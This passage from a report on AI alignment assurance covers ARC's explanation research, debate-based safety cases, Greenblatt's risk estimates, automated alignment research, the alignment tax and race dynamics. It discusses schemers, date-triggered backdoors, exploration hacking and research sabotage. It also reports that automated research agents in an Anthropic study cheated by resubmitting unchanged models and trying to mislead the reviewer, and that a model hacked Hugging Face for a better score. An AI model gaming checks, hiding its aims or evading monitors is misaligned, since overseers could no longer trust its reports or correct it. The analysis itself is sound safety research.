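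The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the center's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They tried and failed to fully understand one with 432. Getting from 32 parameters to a trillion takes about 35 doublings. If the size of network that people could understand doubled every four months, as fast as AI time horizons have grown, reaching a trillion parameters would take almost 12 years.

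ARC expects an explanation of a network to be about as long as the network and just as unreadable to people. It wants one algorithm to find the explanation and another to use it, instead of having people do this by hand. Christiano, who returned as executive director in August 2026, describes this in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists tend to assume. He gives less than even odds to the second bet, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the network was. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

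### Debate between models

Debate has a longer history and a more detailed account of what a developer would have to show. Researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to judge answers they could not check on their own. Two copies of a model argue over an answer, a person decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. If honesty is the best strategy in this game, enough training should make the model honest.

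Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, turned this into the outline of a safety case. Most of them work at AISI, and they call it the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

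1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the fraction from rising past a limit ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The result is a limit on the average error rate, so the fourth claim has to cover the worst case. Buhl and colleagues make that claim plausible by restricting what the model can do. One copy can only answer questions. The other runs experiments in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. Under these restrictions, the total loss compared with an aligned model stays within a constant multiple of ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss any one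 decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of decisions. The limit therefore rises only tenfold when the number of decisions rises a hundredfold.

But the limit is useless if ρ is a catastrophe, as it is for the example company, which cannot tolerate even one back door. The debate argument would suit that company only if the company kept the agent away from its products. Buhl and colleagues discuss extending the argument to high-stakes uses, which would take stronger guarantees than the sketch requires.

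Even the low-stakes version depends on unsolved problems. The biggest is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a behaviour so that training cannot reinforce it. A model that never uses its best counterarguments could settle into a dishonest strategy that looks like good play. Buhl and colleagues list six ideas for ruling this out, such as continuing to train one debater against a frozen opponent to see whether it finds better moves. They do not know how to get a robust guarantee, and strongly expect that it will need new techniques for looking inside the model. They do see an advantage over looking for scheming directly, because whether a model is passing up reward is a better-defined question than whether it is scheming.

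Another problem, discovered in 2020, is that a dishonest debater can make an argument whose flaw neither side could find with any feasible amount of computing. Buhl and colleagues rely on a new protocol in which one model breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns them probabilities. They believe that this removes the incentive for such arguments, but it works only on questions where small errors in the probabilities do not change the answer. On other questions, it returns no answer, which is safe but unhelpful. Their approach also depends on human judges being reliable enough, and the evidence on that is mixed. Debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when there was little or no such gap.

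They concluded that, seven years after the first proposal, nobody could yet make a strong alignment argument on this basis. They were hopeful that incremental progress could change that.

### Reading aims from a model's internals

The third method is the most direct. If a model is scheming, something inside it must represent its real aim, and a developer might find that representation. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Examining the model's internal workings might expose it, although no test of its present behaviour would.

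The simplest way to look for deception inside a model is to record its internal activity while it behaves honestly and while it deceives someone, then train a small classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier's error rate on those examples is still only typical-case evidence. To rely on the classifier to catch a real schemer, the developer has to assume that real scheming resembles the examples. Researchers can train a hidden aim into a model and check that the classifier finds it, but nobody knows whether an aim planted on purpose leaves the same traces as one that arises on its own.

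A full account of how the model works would not need that assumption, but the 432-parameter network shows how far off such an account is. Partial mapping has had setbacks too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, methods that had succeeded on artificially simple models failed on real language models in 2024 and 2025, and teams that mapped the same model reported different results. An auditor could hardly accept one team's map as proof that a model has good aims if another team's map contradicted it. There is also a theoretical obstacle, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. This is why ARC wants to watch training as well as inspect the finished network.

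### Greenblatt's case against a four-year deadline

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated how likely these methods were to deliver a high-assurance safety case in time. He used that term for a thorough, auditable argument that an AI company's total existential risk, over its whole lifetime, is below about 0.25%. If companies build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, by early 2029, he put the chance that they succeed in making such a case at under 20%.

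Part of Greenblatt's argument concerns scheming, which he thought fairly likely in advance. He could imagine lowering his estimate to around 3% if the model's design, its behaviour, and experiments on models deliberately made to scheme all pointed against it, and he gave that about a 15% chance. Getting from 3% to 0.25% then takes a further argument that is about 12 times as likely to hold up if the model is safe as if it is not. The odds have to fall from 0.031 (3/97) to 0.0025 (0.25/99.75), a factor of 12.3, which Greenblatt rounds to 13.

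Control is the obvious source of that further argument. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that control could not achieve a tenfold reduction without slowing the company so much that it could not compete, and a 25% chance that it could not achieve even a fourfold one on the same terms. Starting from 3%, a fourfold reduction leaves about 0.8% and a tenfold one about 0.3%, so neither meets the limit alone. If the favourable evidence and the tenfold control argument are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%, and even with both, the company would still be slightly over the limit. Greenblatt thought breakthroughs that supply another factor of 10 or 20 were unlikely in the time available, and that fully reverse-engineering a model was possible but very unlikely.

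These figures are one person's judgments, and the conclusion is sensitive to them, as Greenblatt concedes. Someone four times as optimistic would be at about 0.75% after seeing the same evidence and would need only a threefold reduction, which Greenblatt thinks is probably feasible. A limit of 1%, for which he has some sympathy, would also require only a threefold reduction, from 3%.

Greenblatt's point about security would hold even if every model were honest, so it seems to me the harder half of his argument to escape. A safety case covers a model under its developer's restrictions, and anyone who stole the model would remove them. He held that a high-assurance case would therefore need Security Level 5, the top level in a report by the research organisation RAND, which means protecting a model's parameters against the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most.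 He thought any company was unlikely to reach that level within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity, and that even a limit of 5% would probably require it.

Nearly half of the four years has passed. Buhl and colleagues have shown what a trustworthiness argument could look like, and ARC has its theorem about random networks, but neither would supply any of the missing factor of 12 for a model in use today. The evidence on behaviour has been less favourable than Greenblatt's best case required. According to *Returning to ARC*, the last few years have made one failure look more likely, in which a model still seeks reward and learns only to avoid being penalised. Attackers and defenders now both have access to AI models that can attack a corporate network from start to finish, so it is unclear whether Security Level 5 has become harder to reach. A state that already has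 the best human hackers may gain less from these models than a company that has never had to defend itself at that level.

Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI, which leaves a 70–80% chance that they could in principle work. He sounds more hopeful than Greenblatt, but he is answering a different question. Their figures are compatible because a method can work without anyone being able to show that it does. A company that is 80% likely to be safe has no high-assurance case, and it can't tell whether it is in the unsafe 20%.

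### Steps that can run side by side

A company that starts late will want to catch up by hiring. How much this helps depends on how the work divides. If S months of the research have to happen in sequence and P months can be spread over more people, then k times as many people finish in

R(k) = S + P/k

months. Suppose that half of the illustration's 24 months is sequential. Doubling the staff cuts the programme to 18 months and quadrupling it to 15, and no number of people can bring it below 12. If only a quarter is sequential, quadrupling the staff gets it down to 10.5 months.

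Some of this work can be done in parallel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its search for new estimators extremely parallelizable, since one academic can work on transformers while another works on a model from condensed matter physics. ARC has opened part of the search to the public through a contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, to improve its algorithms for random networks. In debate research, separate teams could try all six ideas about exploration hacking at once while others test human judges.

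Other steps have to happen in order. ARC can't recruit a hundred people to describe structure in trained networks until somebody has worked out one example of such a description. Defining the behaviour to reward depends on knowing how the estimators will work, and ARC does not expect to test ideas for a definition for years. *AlgZoo* argues that researchers probably need to find models with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand ones with billions. Whichever method matures first, a developer has to try it on weaker models before relying on it for a dangerous one.

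ARC's record suggests that the sequential part of the research is large. The Alignment Research Center says its work went faster in 2025, when it was four years old, than at any time since 2022, mostly because it had settled on the concrete goal of outperforming sampling. Finding the right question took longer than answering the first version of it, and more staff probably would not have shortened that search much. A research time of 24 months therefore looks optimistic for this method, and every extra four months halves the ability level at which the alarm has to sound.

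### Whether early work teaches anything

If much of the work is sequential, a developer should start it early. One objection is that early work is wasted because researchers can learn little from weak models. Amodei makes a version of this argument about the 2023 calls for a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any real extent, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

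He is right about much empirical research. Nobody could have studied how agents conspire before there were agents capable of it, and some interpretability methods worked on simple models but failed on real ones, which shows that research on weak models can mislead. The objection is much weaker for theory. ARC published the technique behind its 2026 theorem in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and a random network is the same mathematical object however capable the best models are. The obfuscated arguments problem, described in 2020, still shapes the design of debate protocols.

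In 2016, before the transformer existed, Christiano described what he expected powerful AI to look like, and he thinks the description fits 2026 well. He expects the change from today's AI to broadly superhuman AI to be no larger than the change since 2016. He argues that a model that hacks Hugging Face for a better score needs only more ability, not a new idea, to try something much worse, so waiting for current methods to fail may not reveal how to replace them. However, he now thinks that in 2016 he undervalued scientific understanding of how models learn, and that work on it should make up the large majority of alignment research.

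That concession raises the better objection that the same people might reduce risk more by pushing existing methods harder. Christiano counts this among the main arguments against a project like ARC. He believes developers are nowhere near the limits of their current methods, and that a takeover could well happen because companies applied those methods badly, even though they would have worked if applied well. The weeks of missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack suggest he is right about the room for improvement.

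His estimates allow a rough comparison between ARC's work and an equally large project on existing methods. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to cut the risk of takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Existing methods break down in about a quarter of cases, and the other project would do nothing in those. To do as much good, it would have to cut the risk by a little over half a percentage point in the remaining cases. Good projects may achieve that if companies are applying existing methods badly. Greenblatt argues that companies probably won't be able to make high-assurance cases, so he is less keen on tests designed only to support one. He prefers work that would either produce clear evidence of danger or help a hurried developer choose between techniques.

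One critic who replied to Christiano thinks that most of what passes for alignment work is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique companies actually use has a chance of scaling much further. Christiano thinks adjustments to current techniques are more likely to help than the critic does, but neither offered a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

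The two kinds of work need not compete for the same months, however. A company can add monitors, better training tasks and more reviewers fairly late and still benefit, but it cannot make up lost years on theoretical steps that must be done in order. That favours putting most people on existing methods and starting a smaller group on the theoretical steps now. The smaller group's work could be useful even if it fails. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is wrong, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months of his return, which means by August 2027. A developer that learned this by then could stop counting on mechanistic explanations while it still had time to plan without them.

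## Whether AI labour can shorten the research time

Hiring more people shortens only the parts of the research that can run in parallel. AI systems might also shorten the parts that have to happen in order, because they can work faster than people. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes using AI to speed up safety research as the AI companies' main alignment strategy.

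*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to check the next. A company builds agents that can run safety experiments and confirms that they are not scheming. These agents and human researchers then gather evidence about a more capable successor. If the evidence shows a low enough risk, the successor joins the workforce and helps to assess the generation after it. People hand over more of the research at each step.

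### Greenblatt's six extra years

Greenblatt took this plan into account when he estimated that companies had under a 20% chance of making a high-assurance safety case within four years. He assumed, quite optimistically, that a company would have one year with AI systems that triple the rate of research labour and another with systems that increase it tenfold. He also assumed that the company would lose half the benefit to integration delays, safety restrictions and the particular difficulty of speeding up safety work.

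A year at triple speed adds two years of work to the one that would have happened anyway, and a year at ten times the normal speed adds nine. Half of those 11 added years is 5.5, close to Greenblatt's figure of six, five of which he attributes to the tenfold systems. With the gain halved, four calendar years would contain almost ten years of research, and the 24-month programme in the illustration would take between four and five months with the tenfold systems.

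The estimate depends on how long the tenfold systems are available. Greenblatt expects them to arrive less than a year before AI that outperforms top human experts. If the company has them for only six months, the total gain falls from 5.5 years to about 3.3.

Faster labour also does not shorten steps that wait on something else, such as a training run or a human decision. If such waiting takes up a quarter of the 24 months, making labour ten times faster cuts the programme only to about eight months.

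### Trusting the systems that do the work

Most of the gain comes from the systems that are hardest to assure. Before a company relies on tenfold systems for safety research, it needs strong grounds to believe that they aren't sabotaging it. But the threefold year adds only about one extra year of research before those systems arrive, so the company has to assure them with little more research than people could have done alone. Greenblatt doubts that the tenfold systems would be even four times less likely to scheme than the expert-beating systems that follow. He thinks it plausible that, if progress is very fast, the tenfold systems would be harder to assure than the later ones, because so little AI help would be available by then.

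The chance of a mistake also grows over the generations. Suppose each assessment has an independent 2% chance of passing a scheming agent. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. To keep the total at Greenblatt's limit of 0.25%, the chance per assessment could be only about 0.025%. One mistake can also cause others, because a scheming agent that passes can help its successors pass.

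Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan to use AI labour for this research could fail even if no agent schemes. Someone has to judge what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one, and people often get this wrong. If developers train agents on human approval, the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers tend to miss.

The errors in AI-written research may also share a cause. Suppose a company starts with a 20% chance that its next agent is scheming, and AI researchers write ten papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on one false assumption and so provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 2%, about 80 times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to have more of these shared errors than human research, because copies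 of one model have the same parameters and training.

A company can use AI systems it doesn't trust for some of the research by giving them work it can check independently. A computer can verify a formal proof whoever wrote it, and ARC can compare a new estimator with sampling on a network whose true average it knows. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers using AI systems that might be scheming for such work until it yields enough research to rule out scheming. He finds the idea frightening and would look for another plan first. A schemer could also withhold good results, which is much harder to detect than submitting bad ones.

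### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, provides the most direct evidence on what AI researchers can do. It covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery, leaks of private information and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train a small open-weight model out of it. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could read one another's results, but they could not see the test questions or train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

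Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to close the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

They maximised the geometric mean of this share across the benchmarks, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. An automatic check rejected methods that damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

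The agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic reports in its own summary that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also held in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is biased upwards because it was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 20% is an average over six researchers, and the agents' best method was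 only about 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could supply promising methods for people to refine.

Model usage cost about $4 per agent-hour, so running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 cost of one eight-hour day for a researcher paid $150 an hour.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a smaller contest in which people could revise their methods. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, with a score of 0 for doing no better than the weak model and 1 for reaching the strong model's full potential. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production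 training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tried only one idea with a simple scoring method, so the failure may be weak evidence about automated research in general.

The August study came closer to the real plan by having a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive, but the search optimised for that same audit. The two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about seven weeks of progress at 15 points a year.

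### Why fixing known failures is typical-case evidence

A better benchmark score is evidence about how a model behaves in typical cases, and the unseen benchmark and the Petri audit only add more cases to the sample. Automated researchers could train the example company's coding agent to a perfect score on a deception benchmark, and the agent could still plant a back door when it finds the logging switched off.

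Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. They propose work on estimating rare risks accurately enough for agents to reduce them, which is close to ARC's aim. They did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

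The agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

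### Carlsmith's account of how automation could fail

Carlsmith thinks developers have a real chance of safely automating alignment research. They could fail because they cannot judge the work, because the agents scheme, or because they run out of time, data or other resources. Some kinds of research are harder to judge than others, and the worst-case methods need every kind he distinguishes.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from worst-case assurance |
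|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | The score went up or it didn't | A more accurate estimator for random networks |
| Ordinary science and mathematics | Experiments, predictions and proofs | Whether a detector finds an aim that researchers planted |
| Conceptual research | People think about it and often disagree | Which behaviour to reward, or whether planted aims resemble natural ones |

He is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or proof. Developers could then use large amounts of this research to improve their methods for judging conceptual work, for example by studying how a model's behaviour on easy tasks predicts its behaviour on harder ones. Starting with checkable research is sensible, but ARC cannot yet hand several of the conceptual steps to more people. AI labour may therefore speed up the work that can be done in parallel well before it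 speeds up the steps that must be done in sequence.

Carlsmith considers the shortage of resources extremely serious and has no clever remedy for it. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. AI systems also do much better at tasks for which developers have built special tools and training, so they improve more slowly at neglected tasks. Even a company with excellent automated researchers could have too few months to use them, or give them too little computing power and staff time. He therefore thinks slowing capability research remains important even if automation works.

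### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI backed the plan early and ran into the resource problem. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing. The company gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the team.

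The team lasted about ten months. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised share of compute. One said OpenAI never made clear whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left, Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. Lawfare quotes Leike as saying the team had been "struggling for compute".

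OpenAI ended the team before anyone could test its central idea, so this history is weak evidence about whether AI can do alignment research. It is stronger evidence that a company may fail to supply what its own plan requires, since Leike's public statement supports the anonymous accounts. OpenAI has since reported that the working weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area.

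### The speed of safety and capability research

AI labour also speeds up capability research, which shortens the time available. In the alarm formula, research takes R/T doublings. If AI makes safety research s times as fast and capability progress c times as fast, this becomes

(R/T) × (c/s)

If the research and the doublings speed up equally, the research still takes the same number of doublings. But the alarm has to sound earlier, because the three months between tests and the month for a decision now contain more doublings. The figures below use the earlier illustration of 24 months of research and a starting doubling time of four months.

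| Speed of safety research | Speed of capability progress | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 20 minutes |
| Unchanged | 2 times | 9 seconds |
| 2 times | 2 times | 10 minutes |
| 3 times | 2 times | 39 minutes |
| 10 times | 2 times | 4.5 hours |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2 seconds |

If capabilities progress twice as fast as before, which is close to METR's November estimate for Anthropic, safety research would have to go 2.4 times as fast just to keep the alarm at 20 minutes. The four-month doubling time may already include some of that acceleration. If so, the loss in the table is too large.

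Capability research has the advantage of clear feedback. A developer trains a model, scores it on a benchmark and adjusts the training, and AI agents can do much of this themselves. frmsaul notes that benchmarks for AI research ability already exist and that some data companies sell tasks for training that ability, and urges safety researchers to build more of their own. Agents' success varies greatly between tasks. OpenAI puts its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

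However, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers is holding alignment back, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If capability research is mainly short of computing power, cheap AI labour would help alignment more. The August study fits this, since each attempt needed only half an hour on one processor. But Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability because each experiment would take so long.

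Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, argues that developers should deliberately direct frontier AI labour towards safety. This could raise s relative to c if the labour arrives in time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Greenblatt's threefold and tenfold periods would then each last much less than a year. If each lasted three months, they would add about 1.4 years of research instead of 5.5.

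## Alignment tax, competition and sunk investment

Even if AI labour makes strict methods quicker to develop, a company still has to be willing to accept the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned or assured system instead of the cheapest one. A company that knows it is late may still put off the switch because its rivals aren't accepting the tax or because it has built its business around its current methods.

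### What the tax has cost so far

The extra computing is the easiest part of the alignment tax to measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with weapons. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but they raised the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and caused about one extra refusal in every 260 ordinary requests. A redesign, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), sends everything through a filter that uses little computing and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. It used about a fortieth as much computing as the baseline its designers started from, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. This part of the tax can therefore fall quickly once engineers work on it.

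OpenAI's new monitoring of its agents has a similar overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts at about 20% of computing. If that overhead applied to everything the company runs, and its supply of computing doubled every year, it would set the company back by about three months of growth (log₂(1.2) ≈ 0.26 years). The setback is smaller if the monitoring covers only some of the work.

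A developer that delays falls further behind when its rivals improve faster. If a rival's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by 6% in 11 days, the length of OpenAI's longest full stop so far, and by 27% in six weeks, which is how long Anthropic has postponed its next model. It grows 64-fold in the 24 months that the illustration allows for research.

How much of that delay a company faces depends on when it starts the research. If it does the research alongside its ordinary work and finishes before its models become dangerous, it avoids the delay and pays only for the researchers and their computing. If it starts late, it has to either stop and wait for the research, losing up to two years of progress, or carry on without assurance.

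Customers are the first to notice lost performance. Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) that Anthropic was trying in September to ease some of the safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models, because customers had complained about how often the models refused requests. Stricter assurance could be far more disruptive than a few refusals. The example company would have to give up its product to rely on the debate-based safety case.

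All these measurements come from safeguards against misuse or from monitoring meant to contain a model. Nobody has measured the tax on a worst-case argument about a model's own aims, because nobody has made such an argument. The closest thing to an estimate is Greenblatt's guess at the probability that control is unaffordable.

### A game between two firms

Suppose the example company has one rival, and each must choose between strict methods and cheap ones. The numbers are each outcome's value to the company and then to the rival, including the risk of an accident.

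| | Rival uses strict methods | Rival uses cheap methods |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses strict methods | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| Company uses cheap methods | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival uses strict methods, the company gets 6 from cheap methods and 5 from strict ones. If the rival uses cheap methods, the company gets 2 from cheap methods and 1 from strict ones. Cheap methods are better for the company either way, and the same reasoning applies to the rival. Both therefore choose cheap methods and get 2, when they could each have had 5 by using strict ones. Neither can fix this alone, because a company that switches to strict methods by itself drops from 2 to 1.

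Now suppose that anyone who uses cheap methods pays a penalty of 2.

| | Rival uses strict methods | Rival uses cheap methods |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses strict methods | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Company uses cheap methods | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A firm now gets 5 rather than 4 by choosing strict methods against a strict rival, and 1 rather than 0 against a rival using cheap methods, so both firms choose strict methods and get 5. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, but a penalty of 2 leaves room for imperfect enforcement because it still works if the enforcer catches more than half of the violations.

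But the penalty has to apply to both firms. If it applies only to the company, the company adopts strict assurance while its rival does not, and the company's payoff is 1 instead of 2. A firm in that position is likely to lobby against the rule, even if it would welcome the same rule for everyone.

A company's own fear can have the same effect as the penalty. If its managers believe that cheap methods add more than 1 to the company's expected loss, strict methods are the better choice even without a regulator. The dispute about typical-case evidence therefore affects which methods companies choose. A company that trusts its clean test results will estimate a low added loss and stay in the trap, while one that thinks a scheming model would pass the same tests may not.

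Firms that compete repeatedly can also keep each other strict. Suppose each round counts d times as much as the one before it, and each firm cuts corners permanently once it sees the other do so. Staying strict is worth 5/(1 − d). Cutting corners first is worth 6 now and 2 in every later round, or 6 + 2d/(1 − d). Staying strict is at least as good if d is 1/4 or more, which is an easy condition to meet. But if the other firm takes k rounds to notice the cheating, the condition becomes d^k ≥ 1/4. With a lag of four rounds, d has to be at least 0.71. Rivals can inspect a released model within days, but a developer could cut corners unnoticed for months on a model that it uses only internally. And if the winner of one round takes the whole market, or gains control of more than a market, there is no later round to deter cheating.

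### How far a lead goes

In the two-firm game, neither rival is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which some teams are ahead. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, and its AI is safe with probability s. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a rival's safe win is worth as much to a team as its own, and at e = 1 it is worth no more than a disaster.

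Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to the follower. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower overtakes when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

so the most safety the leader can afford is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than that. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

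| Lead Δ | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With complete enmity, the leader gives up exactly its lead for safety. Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous, and so does information about capabilities. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is complete, two teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's each choose a safety level of 1/2. If they know both capabilities, the average lead is 1/3, so the average safety level falls to 1/3. With five teams, the level is 1/5 without this information and 1/6 with it. A team that sees a rival just behind it knows that extra precautions could lose it the race, and AI companies can see how close their rivals are on public leaderboards every week. The information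 that helps in the repeated game is about which methods a rival uses, not how capable its models are.

The model exaggerates by assuming a single winner and no benefit to a company from safety except a lower chance of disaster. In reality, several AI companies share the market, and customers also pay for reliability. Still, the idea that a lead gives a company time to work on safety fits how the companies themselves describe their position. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. On those figures, neither any company nor the United States has a lead long enough for a 24-month programme.

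### Money already spent and the cost of switching

Suppose the example company has spent $500 million on its coding agent and the tests that support it. Changing to strict methods would cost another $230 million. The switch is worthwhile if it reduces expected harm to the company and everyone else by more than $230 million. The $500 million is spent either way, so it should not affect the choice. A manager who makes the sunk-cost error of adding it to the cost of switching will demand a benefit of $730 million, and will reject a switch that reduces expected harm by $400 million.

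The $230 million is different because the company pays it only if it switches. Switching costs like this are real and tend to grow the longer a company waits.

| Switching cost | What the company would have to change | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Benchmarks and monitors that score sampled behaviour | $40 million |
| Staff | Teams hired and trained to fix observed faults | $30 million |
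| Training pipelines | The process that produces each model, which may have to start again | $80 million |
| Customers | Products and contracts that assume the agent's present speed and freedom | $80 million |

A developer that uses its own models also loses their labour if it withdraws them. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* cites Anthropic's report of June 2026 that its own model writes more than 80% of the code it ships. If Anthropic had to withdraw that model until it could make a worst-case argument for it, it would lose most of its programming labour just when it needed to build new safeguards.

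Contracts for computing lie somewhere between sunk costs and switching costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. The SpaceXAI contract comes to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's reading of the share prospectus, puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate he gives, $16.8 billion a quarter. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

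If Anthropic owes the money whatever it does, the debt is no reason to avoid a delay, and it can use idle training capacity to serve customers or do safety research. But the debt makes a fall in revenue more dangerous. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that most of its revenue depends on usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. A company in that position can survive a delay of weeks but might not survive one of years. It is therefore reasonable to fear a long delay, and cheapest to plan for one before signing contracts with fixed costs.

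### A clean record on weaker models

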